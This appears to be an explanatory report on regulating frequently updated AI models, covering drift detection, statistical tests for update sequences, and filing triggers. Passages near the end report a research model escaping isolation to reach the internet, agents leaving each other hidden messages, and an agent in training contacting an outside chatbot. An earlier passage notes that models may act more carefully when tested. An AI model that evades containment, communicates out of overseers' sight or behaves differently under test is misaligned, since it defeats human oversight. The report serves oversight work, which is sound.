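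Replacing a model can move a bias from one part of a decision to another, as well as shrink or enlarge it. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

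Facchini also compared how much notice companies promise before they retire a standard model with what they gave:

| Company | Promised notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The model in the study is still in service |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, a host | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

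None of these promises covers a full year, and OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced this in its changelog, but the model's answers contain no notice of the change.

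Facchini recommends that auditors run a new audit whenever the model changes, and that every response be labeled with the version that produced it. Auditors could also test successive models from one provider to see which biases persist. These are sensible additions to a yearly deadline. But it is much easier to run a new audit after an announced retirement than after an unannounced change, and no company announced the shift in GPT-4.1's answers.

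### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes without access to the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap method based on how a model chooses its next word. The model gives every possible word a score. At the lowest "temperature" (a setting that controls randomness), it should always choose the highest-scoring word. For a few prompts, however, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic decide between them, so either word may appear when the prompt is repeated. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the same word then appears almost every time.

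The method has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep five for which the first word of the answer varies.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each word appears.
3. Later, send each of them three more times.
4. Compare the new answers with the record, and average the differences across the five prompts.

Suppose that one prompt originally produced "red" 25 times and "blue" 25 times, and that all three new answers are "red". That could easily be luck, because an unchanged model would give three matching answers a quarter of the time:

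2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

If all five prompts are evenly split, the chance that every one of them gives three matching answers is much smaller:

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

A tester who checked every hour would make 8,760 checks a year and still get eight or nine false alarms of this kind. When monitoring real services, the researchers checked once a day and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it would rate the changed one as more suspicious about 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87 per cent for models altered by a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, the next best method that uses only a model's answers scored 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random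 guessing.

They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others remain unconfirmed. The method needs prompts that produce a tie, and the researchers found one on at most 78 per cent of the 131 services they searched. They left out the more expensive services, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

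A method this sensitive can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. One step of fine-tuning would rarely matter to users, and a routine change of chips can also alter a model's answers. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question the provider but weak grounds for a penalty. Officials could compare alarms with the provider's log, ask about any the log doesn't explain, and run slower safety tests if the reply is unsatisfactory.

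Testers can also compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so a substitute gives a different mix of answers. The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another and report high detection rates from 250 requests per test, which cost less than five cents. A different system prompt or other setting could also produce a positive result, and the test cannot identify the cause.

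Some changes are harder to see than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a small open model that the testers had compressed by storing its weights with fewer digits. With one type of prompt, 42 per cent of the compressed model's answers gave it away. If a host sent one request in ten to that version, a tester would need about 72 questions for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such answer:

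ln(1/0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 71.3

With another type of prompt, it could be detected from only 6 per cent of its answers, barely more than the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Small changes in temperature were not detected.

Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect for the same reason. Even in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, a tester who sent 15 questions to Sonnet 4 would have expected only two or three to reach the wrong servers. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test questions and send them to the original model. Testers can make this harder by changing their prompts and mixing them with ordinary requests.

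Many providers' contracts also discourage such testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either prohibit benchmarking or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. They recommend legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. Without that protection, a disclosure law would be much harder to enforce, because outsiders could break a contract by checking whether a provider had disclosed its changes.

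### Material changes in government systems

American government agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and class several hundred of them as high-impact. When an agency updates a system that helps decide who receives disability benefits, it may in effect change the rule for applicants without changing any regulation. Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on for such decisions and treat some updates as "material model changes".

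An update is material if it significantly affects the results, the reasoning behind them or the people concerned. Caputo suggests examining whether approval rates change, whether the system relies on different factors, whether particular groups fare differently, and whether the system's basic design is new. After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. It would only have to log smaller changes.

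An agency could run the old and new versions of a benefits system on the same 10,000 past claims. If the old version recommends approving 6,200 and the new one 5,700, the approval rate has fallen by five percentage points. That would be material if the agency had set a limit of three points in advance. Because the claims are the same, a change in applicants can't explain the fall. The agency should also compare results for different groups, since a fall for older applicants could cancel out a rise for younger ones.

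Changes in a model's reasoning matter because applicants need to know which evidence to prepare. A new version might give more weight to medical records and less to work history while approving the same share of claims. Caputo suggests comparing the model's internal activity before and after an update, but acknowledges that humans cannot yet interpret this activity well in the most advanced models. A simpler check is to alter one detail in a past claim, such as the length of the applicant's last job, and see whether each version's recommendation changes.

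This approach suits government systems because, unlike a general-purpose chatbot, each has a defined task and a stock of past cases. It also puts the duty on the agency, which often buys its model from a company that decides when to change it. Like a medical device maker, the agency should therefore insist on a fixed snapshot of the model, and its contract should give it enough notice to test the replacement before the company withdraws the old version.

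## How small updates add up: statistical tests for a sequence of changes

An agency that compares each new version of a system only with the one before it can approve a large decline in small steps. Suppose a screening tool detects 90 per cent of the patients who have a disease. Its maker may release an update every month, provided that the update loses no more than 0.5 percentage points of sensitivity against the previous version. If every update loses the full 0.5 points, sensitivity after a year is:

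90 − (12 × 0.5) = 84 per cent

The tool now misses 16 in every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10, although each of the twelve updates stayed within its limit and correctly passed its test.

Wrong results add up too. A test on a limited number of patients will sometimes pass a harmful update by luck. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent, and the maker proposes 24 harmful updates over two years, each tested on new patients. The chance that at least one passes is:

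1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 per cent

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give a general formula for the chance that at least one of G harmful updates passes when each passes with probability η. The chance is 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ, which approaches 1 as G grows. Most makers also propose good updates, so 71 per cent is pessimistic. If only six of the 24 updates were harmful, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

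A stricter test would reduce the number of lucky passes, but it would not stop permitted losses from adding up.

### Bio-creep

Statisticians already knew from drug trials that small losses can add up. Regulators can approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, patients can end up with a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, which statisticians call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen with medical software, which companies can change much more often than drugs.

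They simulated companies that kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic tool, and ran each simulation 50 times. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them rose. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. In another, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately declined and recovered.

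| Policy | Which updates it approves | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | All | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | Those acceptable against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Those acceptable against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Those acceptable against every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
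| BABR | As BAC, but with a limit that loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

The Reset policy allowed bio-creep. It approved about nine updates in the steady-decline simulation, and the tool lost seven points of sensitivity and almost as much specificity. The Baseline policy prevented this but did badly when performance rose and fell between versions, because a tool that had improved could lose most of its gains and still be acceptable compared with the original. Only BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

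BAC stands for "bad approval count". A bad approval is one that is unacceptable against any version approved earlier, and the policy limits the expected number of these within a moving window of time. The limit in the simulations was 0.2 per window of 15 periods, or on average no more than one bad approval in five windows. BABR, "bad approval and benchmark ratios", limits a ratio instead:

expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected number of new benchmarks)

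A benchmark is an approved version that tests have shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The policy counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly equal versions. The policy also limits the share of benchmarks that are not real improvements.

This protection slows good updates. When every proposed version was four points better than the current one on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent under BAC, 77.1 under Reset and 79.0 under Blind. Never updating gave 68.2 per cent, much lower than even the most cautious updating policy. The simulations show that bio-creep can happen and that a policy can prevent it, but they don't measure how often real companies propose versions that get steadily worse.

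### Comparing with a fixed version

The simplest remedy for accumulating losses is to compare every update with a reference version that does not change:

new sensitivity ≥ reference sensitivity − permitted loss

With a reference of 90 per cent and a permitted loss of 0.5 points, the screening tool could never fall below 89.5 per cent, however many updates its maker released. If the tool later improves to 95 per cent, the authority should make the better version the reference. The reference can then move up but not down, which avoids the weakness of the Baseline policy. Testers should run the old and new versions on the same patients, because the old version's recorded score may have been high by chance.

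China's medical device regulator already compares retrained models with a fixed baseline. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a company that retrains a device's model on new data must file if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. A company therefore can't avoid filing just by keeping each update small.

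A small test can easily miss a real decline. If a device detects 90 per cent of cases in one sample of 300 patients and its successor detects 85 per cent in another, the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the true loss could be as large as ten points. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) notes that finding no significant loss is different from showing that any loss is within a limit. A non-inferiority test, like those in some device update plans, requires the company to show that any loss is within the limit, so a small sample makes an update harder to approve.

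### Sharing an error budget

An authority can limit lucky passes by capping the chance of error across the whole series and giving each update a share of it. If the cap is 5 per cent and the company will propose 24 updates, each test may have an error rate of 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21 per cent. The chance of passing at least one harmful update is then at most 5 per cent, instead of 71 per cent.

An equal split works only if everyone knows the number of updates in advance. Sun, Zeng and Wang use shares that shrink, so that the series can continue indefinitely. Apart from a small reserve for errors in the reference version, update number r gets:

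δᵣ = 6δ ÷ (π²r²)

Here δ is the total budget. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed the total. With a budget of 5 per cent:

| Update | Equal split over 24 updates | Shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.21% | 3.04% |
| 2nd | 0.21% | 0.76% |
| 12th | 0.21% | 0.021% |
| 24th | 0.21% | 0.0053% |
| 25th | Nothing left | 0.0049% |

Later updates need stronger evidence, and a hospital may eventually run out of patients to test them on. Under BAC, the error rates of the tests in a window must add up to no more than 20 per cent, so fifteen tests with equal shares would get about 1.3 per cent each. Once a test leaves the window, its share returns to the error budget, so testing can continue, but the limit applies to each window and not to the tool's whole life. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates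 in between to an automatic policy. An authority could grant a new error budget after each full review.

Sun, Zeng and Wang avoid the shortage of data by simulating new data for every update. They tested an AI program that judges whether two drug products deliver the same amount of medicine to the body. Another model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The program was supposed to declare non-equivalent products equivalent no more than 5 per cent of the time. When every update went ahead untested, the rate reached 9.8 per cent. With a fixed reference, an error budget and new simulated data, the rate stayed at or below 4.5 per cent, and the program's ability to recognise equivalent products was 82 per cent of what the best valid updates would have achieved.

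This method works because the testers know the right answer in a simulated study. Simulating realistic conversations with a chatbot and knowing which answers were right would be much harder. Error budgets have wider uses, though. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies one to AI agents that modify themselves.

Testers can also reduce the number of cases that experts must check in each comparison. If two versions give the same answer to a case, that case can't make one more accurate than the other, so experts need to check only the cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.3 per cent of cases, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.3 points, and testers can establish that limit without experts. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, tested this idea on 785 pairs of models. Of the harmless updates, 56 per cent passed without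 any expert labels. Where labels were necessary, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases regardless of disagreement. An authority that already used a fixed set of prompts to detect drift could measure disagreement on them with little extra work. However, if testers compare each version only with its predecessor, even losses of 0.3 points will add up.

### Reusing test questions

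Reusing test cases, as Fibresolve's maker did, can lead a company to fit its system to them. In an extreme case, a new version could get every stored test case right and every other case wrong.

Ordinary selection causes a milder form of this problem. A developer who tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score will often pick one that was lucky. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to conventional prediction models across five datasets. If developers accepted every update that raised the validation score, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the accepted updates were no better, or were worse, on new data. This was true of 38 to 64 per cent of updates that appeared to gain half a point or less. Sunaryono's method selects an update on one part of the data, tests it on another and accepts it only if chance is unlikely to explain the gain. This reduced the share of false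 improvements to 1.7 per cent or less in each dataset.

If test data are too scarce to replace, the testers can limit what the developer learns from the data. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has four FDA co-authors, describes a method that tells the developer only whether each update passed. Each test can then lead to at most two possible next proposals, one after a pass and one after a failure, so a series of T tests involves at most 2ᵀ − 1 possible comparisons, which is 31 for five tests but 16,777,215 for 24. Splitting the error budget equally among these comparisons would block most good updates. The method instead passes an approved update's share on to later tests and allows for the similarity between successive versions.

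Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give a formula for dividing the budget. If the developer submits one candidate at a time, and p of the earlier candidates have passed, test number t gets:

α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

Here α is the total budget, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p passes could fall among the earlier tests. With a budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets 1.25 per cent. The 24th, after five passes, gets about six billionths of 1 per cent.

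That sounds impossibly strict, but the evidence a test needs grows much more slowly than its share shrinks. The smallest improvement that it can reliably detect is roughly:

√(2d × ln(2 ÷ share) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of questions, and d is the proportion on which one version succeeds and the other fails. With 10,000 questions and d at 5 per cent, the first test can detect an improvement of about 0.7 percentage points, and the 24th can detect one of about 1.6. A large secret test can therefore remain useful for years.

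In live experiments of 200 rounds each, up to 20.7 per cent of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements. This method accepted no such changes, and its final systems performed almost as well as the best from any method. But it tests for improvements, so a security repair that left accuracy unchanged would fail. A rule for AI updates would instead have to test whether an update reduces performance by more than a set limit.

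Telling a provider only "pass" or "fail" also makes repairs harder, because the provider can't see which answers were unsafe. An authority could show the provider the questions its system failed, then replace those questions with new ones.

### When conditions change

The guarantees behind BAC and BABR assume that patients and data stay much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated conditions in which different versions were better at different times, BAC approved updates that soon became worse choices. Its average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating.

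Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method that adjusts how strictly it approves updates. It runs several approval policies side by side, from one that approves every update to one that never lets the system answer. After each period, it gives more weight to the policies that would have done best on the latest data. The system can also decline to answer, for example by leaving the case to a doctor, but each refusal carries a fixed penalty. If conditions change by no more than a set amount in each period, the method can keep the average loss from errors and refusals below that penalty plus a chosen margin.

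Feng tried the method on ten years of intensive care records, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The original model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period. Approving every quarterly update lowered the average loss to 0.075, and Feng's method kept it at about 0.08 without relying on every update being good. An approval rule that blocks most updates can also do harm. In a second trial, the average error of a model that predicted star ratings from written reviews rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars when nobody updated it.

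The method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which hospitals have for deaths but not for many diagnoses. The average can also stay within its limit despite one very bad month.

### Recipe cards

When an authority approves future retraining in advance, it approves a procedure whose results do not exist yet. Repeating the procedure can produce a different model each time, because details such as the order of the training examples are random. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses "recipe" to mean everything except chance that determines the result, including the starting model, the data and the software. It proposes a "recipe card" that reports how often a recipe produces a model that misses a required score.

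Researchers surveyed the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. None gave a failure rate, and only three reported results from more than one training run. The researchers then ran 36 training recipes 59 times each. One recipe's models had an average accuracy of 88 per cent, above the required 70, but 12 of the 59 scored below 70, several doing little better than guessing. An authority that saw only the average, or only one good model, would have missed these failures.

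Whoever writes the card must first choose the highest acceptable failure rate, ε, and the highest acceptable chance, δ, of approving a recipe that fails more often than that. If no run fails, the number of runs needed is:

N ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε)

This gives 22 runs with both values at 10 per cent, 59 at 5 per cent and 459 at 1 per cent. A recipe that fails some runs needs more runs to qualify. With both values at 10 per cent, a recipe tested on 59 runs can fail at most two.

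A reliable recipe also makes release tests more effective. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of failed models. If the recipe fails in one update out of five, a failed model will reach users in one update out of 100. If it fails in one update out of 50, that falls to one in 1,000.

A card's result doesn't apply to new data. A recipe that never failed in 59 runs on one task missed the required score in 20 of 29 runs after the researchers adapted it to dialogue. A company that retrains on new data every quarter would strictly need a new card each time. This is practical for short fine-tuning, since 59 runs took less than seven minutes for a small model and about 2.6 hours for one with 15 billion weights, but nobody would repeat the main training of a leading model 59 times. The company also writes its own card, and outsiders can't confirm that it counted every failed run.

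### General-purpose models

An update to a chatbot can affect many different tasks, and *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that a better average can hide a loss in one language or for one group of customers. An authority could require an update to pass a separate test for each important behaviour. This doesn't increase the risk of approving a harmful update, but it blocks many good ones. If a harmless update has a 2 per cent chance of failing each of 100 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least one is:

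1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

Larger tests would reduce these false alarms but require more checking. Testers couldn't rely on Balachandran's shortcut for most chatbot answers, because its guarantee does not cover open-ended answers that someone has to judge.

As in drug trials, testing for rare harms requires large samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the test is the 24th in a series in which each test gets a smaller share of the allowed 5 per cent chance of error, they need about 98,000. A person or another model has to check each conversation for harm.

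A language model may also recognise it is being tested. The guarantee from Sun, Zeng and Wang assumes a system can't tell simulated studies from real ones. If a model behaves more carefully during tests, more test questions of the same kind will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Testers could check a sample of real conversations after a limited release, but by then some people would already have used the update.

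## Applying the designs to a model that is updated every week

The main filing-and-review regimes differ most in how they treat changes a firm makes after its first filing. A firm can make such changes to an AI model every week.

| Regime | Trigger | Review clock | If time runs out | Possible remedies | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | Deal above $133.9 million | 30 days, longer after a second request | Deal may close | Sale of a business, promises about conduct | New filing when a shareholding reaches set levels |
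| US drug trials | First trial of a new drug in people | 30 days | Trial may begin | Changes to the trial, limits on recruitment | Notice before significant changes, no fixed wait |
| US drug approval | Sale of a new drug | Targets of 6 or 10 months | Company keeps waiting | Further studies, limits on prescribing | New evidence can change the label |
| US chemicals | Chemical not on the inventory | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Company keeps waiting | Limits on use, further tests | New notice for listed new uses |
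| US export licences | Listed item, or its destination, buyer or use | 90 days | Exporter keeps waiting | Resale bans, inspections | Licence covers only what the exporter described |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a secret cyber test | Up to 30 days of voluntary access | Developer may release | None in the order | No provision |
| EU general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks, no wait | No approval needed | Safeguards, restriction, recall | Updated report after serious changes, under the voluntary code |
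| California and New York | New or substantially modified frontier model | Report by release, no wait | No approval needed | None before release | New report if the change is substantial |
| China's generative AI filing | Public service that could influence opinion | No published deadline, usually 2 to 5 months | Company keeps waiting | Retraining until officials are satisfied | Duty to report changes, but few appear in the records |
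| US AI devices with update plans | New device, or a change outside its plan | The FDA's device review | Company keeps waiting | Limits written into the plan | Listed updates may go ahead if they pass their tests |

### Sixty-five filings a year

Suppose the provider of a chatbot releases one new base model in a year, retrains it 12 times and makes 52 changes to its configuration, such as a new system prompt or tool. If a law required a filing and a 30-day wait for each change, the provider would file 65 times. The average number of cases open at once would be:

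65 × 30/365 ≈ 5.3

Ten such providers would have about 53 cases open at any time. If each case kept one reviewer busy for the full 30 days, the authority would need at least 53 reviewers.

The changes would also delay each other, because each one builds on those before it. Suppose the provider files a new system prompt on 2 March, then files a retrained model tested with that prompt. If officials object to the prompt on 1 April, the test results in the second filing no longer apply to the system users would get. By then the provider has filed about five further changes. Three such objections a year would force it to retest about 16 other changes.

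A stricter law might require the provider to finish one case before opening the next. The provider could then clear only 12 changes a year. The other 53 would still be waiting in December and would take more than four years to clear at that pace.

The provider would probably respond by saving its changes for one release a month. That would reduce the filings to 12 a year, but each would contain five or six changes, and a problem with one change would delay the rest. Large releases, like OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, also make faults harder to trace.

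### Why an authority would make anyone wait

A waiting period is useful only if it changes what the provider or the authority does. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, draw on economic models of "approval regulation", in which an authority makes a firm test a product and decides from the results whether the firm may release it. The power to refuse release makes firms test more, because the authority usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself.

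In an invented example, a release earns the provider 100 if it is safe and costs the provider 300 if it is harmful. The provider gains on average if:

100 × (1 − p) > 300 × p

The provider would release the product whenever p, the chance of harm, was below 25 per cent. A harmful release also hurts other people. If the total loss is 900 and the gain is still 100, a release is worthwhile only when p is below 10 per cent. A provider that needs approval therefore has to fix the product or keep testing until the chance of harm looks much smaller.

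The same reasoning counts against requiring approval for small changes. If the required tests cost more than a better system prompt is worth, the provider will drop the improvement. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval is the experiments, not the authority's decision.

Drug companies also have a reason to deal honestly with the FDA, because their profits depend on its approval of future products. An AI provider with several large launches a year would have a similar reason.

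Approval suits medicines partly because officials can identify the product, observe the trials and measure known harms such as liver damage. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, AI models fit these conditions poorly. Fine-tuning or new surrounding software can change a model's risks, so it is hard to say when a product is new or to combine evidence about different versions. The FDA can learn from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but in the invented year each version of the chatbot would be in use for an average of 5.6 days.

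Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish the tests they promised. After five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run later studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and Congress added review before sale in the 1930s. An AI authority could likewise begin with reports and a few waiting periods, then add more as tests improved. But this approach would offer little protection if the first serious failure were irreversible.

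### The same year under five triggers

A law that makes only some changes wait needs a trigger to select them. Suppose six problems arise in the invented year, and consider these settings for four of the triggers:

- **Training compute:** the model's total passes 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Capability:** the system's score on a set of hacking tasks rises by five percentage points since the last review.
- **Drift:** the share of unsafe or flattering answers to a fixed set of prompts rises by more than one percentage point since the last review.
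- **Exposure:** staff, outside partners or the public first get the model, or the provider adds a tool that lets it act on other computers.

| Problem | Compute | Capability | Drift | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: the new base model is much better at hacking | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| April: a retrained version flatters users | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| June: a new tool lets the model run commands on other computers | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
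| August: a looser classifier lets dangerous requests through | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| September: longer thinking time improves hacking | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| All year: each retrained version gives 0.2 points more unsafe medication answers | Missed | Missed | Caught at the sixth version | Missed |

The fifth trigger, the size of the developer, selects companies instead of changes.

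#### Training compute and notice before training

If the base model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it needs a filing. Each retrained version might add 1 per cent to a total that has already passed the threshold, and the configuration changes add nothing, so the law covers one change in 65.

A developer can avoid having to notify by stopping training just below the threshold, as some companies keep deal values just below theirs, or by using better training methods that need less computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They also ask how a law should treat a model that keeps learning while people use it. If all the computation it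 used counted as training, the threshold would cover far more models and be a weaker indicator of their abilities.

Compute is more useful as a trigger for notice before training, when there is no finished model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government about planned training runs above a threshold. As models become more dangerous, the government could also require a risk assessment and eventually its approval before training starts. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

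To find unreported runs, auditors could send coded questions to random chips in a data centre. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with an unreported run. Auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

The invented provider would file one such notice. If it did so 30 days before a four-month training run, officials would have about five months to prepare their tests. The notice would cause no delay if the provider filed it while still arranging the computers. But officials could judge only the plan and the security around it, because the model's abilities would still be unknown. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense otherwise.

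#### Measured capability

The capability trigger catches all three changes that make the system better at hacking, provided that testers include the new tool and use the longest thinking time. It misses the flattery change and the others that leave the system's abilities the same. It also requires a lot of work, because testers have to check all 65 changes to find those three.

Developers already use capability triggers internally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists commitments to test models during training and before and after deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

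In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because this definition includes tools, an assessment based on it could detect a change that a test of the model alone would miss.

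A provider can avoid a capability trigger by testing poorly or not testing at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing them. The authority could reduce this problem by running some of the tests itself and requiring the provider to run the rest on a fixed schedule.

#### Drift from a fixed reference

The drift trigger catches the three problems that the capability trigger misses, but only if the prompts include invitations to flatter, questions about medication and attacks on the classifier. The reference must also stay fixed, because no retrained version adds more than 0.2 points of unsafe medication answers, but by the sixth the total increase is 1.2 points.

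The trigger misses the June tool because the model can answer the fixed prompts without using it. It also misses the new base model because a model can refuse the same dangerous requests as its predecessor and still be far more useful to someone who gets past the refusals.

False alarms would add to the filings. If each of the 65 comparisons had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year would be about 48 per cent. An error budget could lower that figure but would require larger tests. A provider could avoid the trigger by training its model on any prompts that officials did not keep secret.

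#### Wider exposure

The exposure trigger requires four filings: one each when the base model reaches staff, partners and the public, and one for the June tool. Identifying these steps requires no new test. But the trigger misses changes to a product that the same people keep using in the same way, including the flattering version and the looser classifier.

OpenAI adopted a company version of this approach in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

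| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Internal deployment matters because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, and outside testers examine its most capable models.

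A trigger based only on public release would have missed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It had used an internal service for software packages to reach the internet, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had left each other messages there.

OpenAI tightened its isolation after the break-in, but on 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took 2.5 hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No filing could work that quickly, so a law that covered training would also need to require monitoring and a way to stop the model.

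OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should be required to have a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If each of the invented provider's monthly retrainings counted as such a run, the provider would need up to 12 of these documents a year.

OpenAI's reviews are internal, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A law could use the same stages but require providers to notify officials before internal deployment and to wait before public release. It would also need to define each stage, or a provider could avoid the wait by calling a service with a million users a "partner preview". A limit on the number of outside users would prevent that.

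#### Size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage mainly on characteristics of the company. In their example, the law would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose failures can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after the company ships it.

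A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase abilities or risks substantially. If the reports were quarterly, the invented provider would file four, plus about three disclosures for the base model, the command tool and the longer thinking time. The flattery and the growing share of unsafe medication answers would appear in these filings only if the provider had noticed them.

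This approach avoids arguments over whether a retrained model is "new". It can also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model's properties, such as poor protection of a secret training method or a disloyal employee with access to safety systems. But the developer would still have to judge which decisions were major, much as California's law leaves developers to define a substantial modification.

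A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already counts companies under common control together, and that so few firms could build a leading model that such tricks would be obvious.

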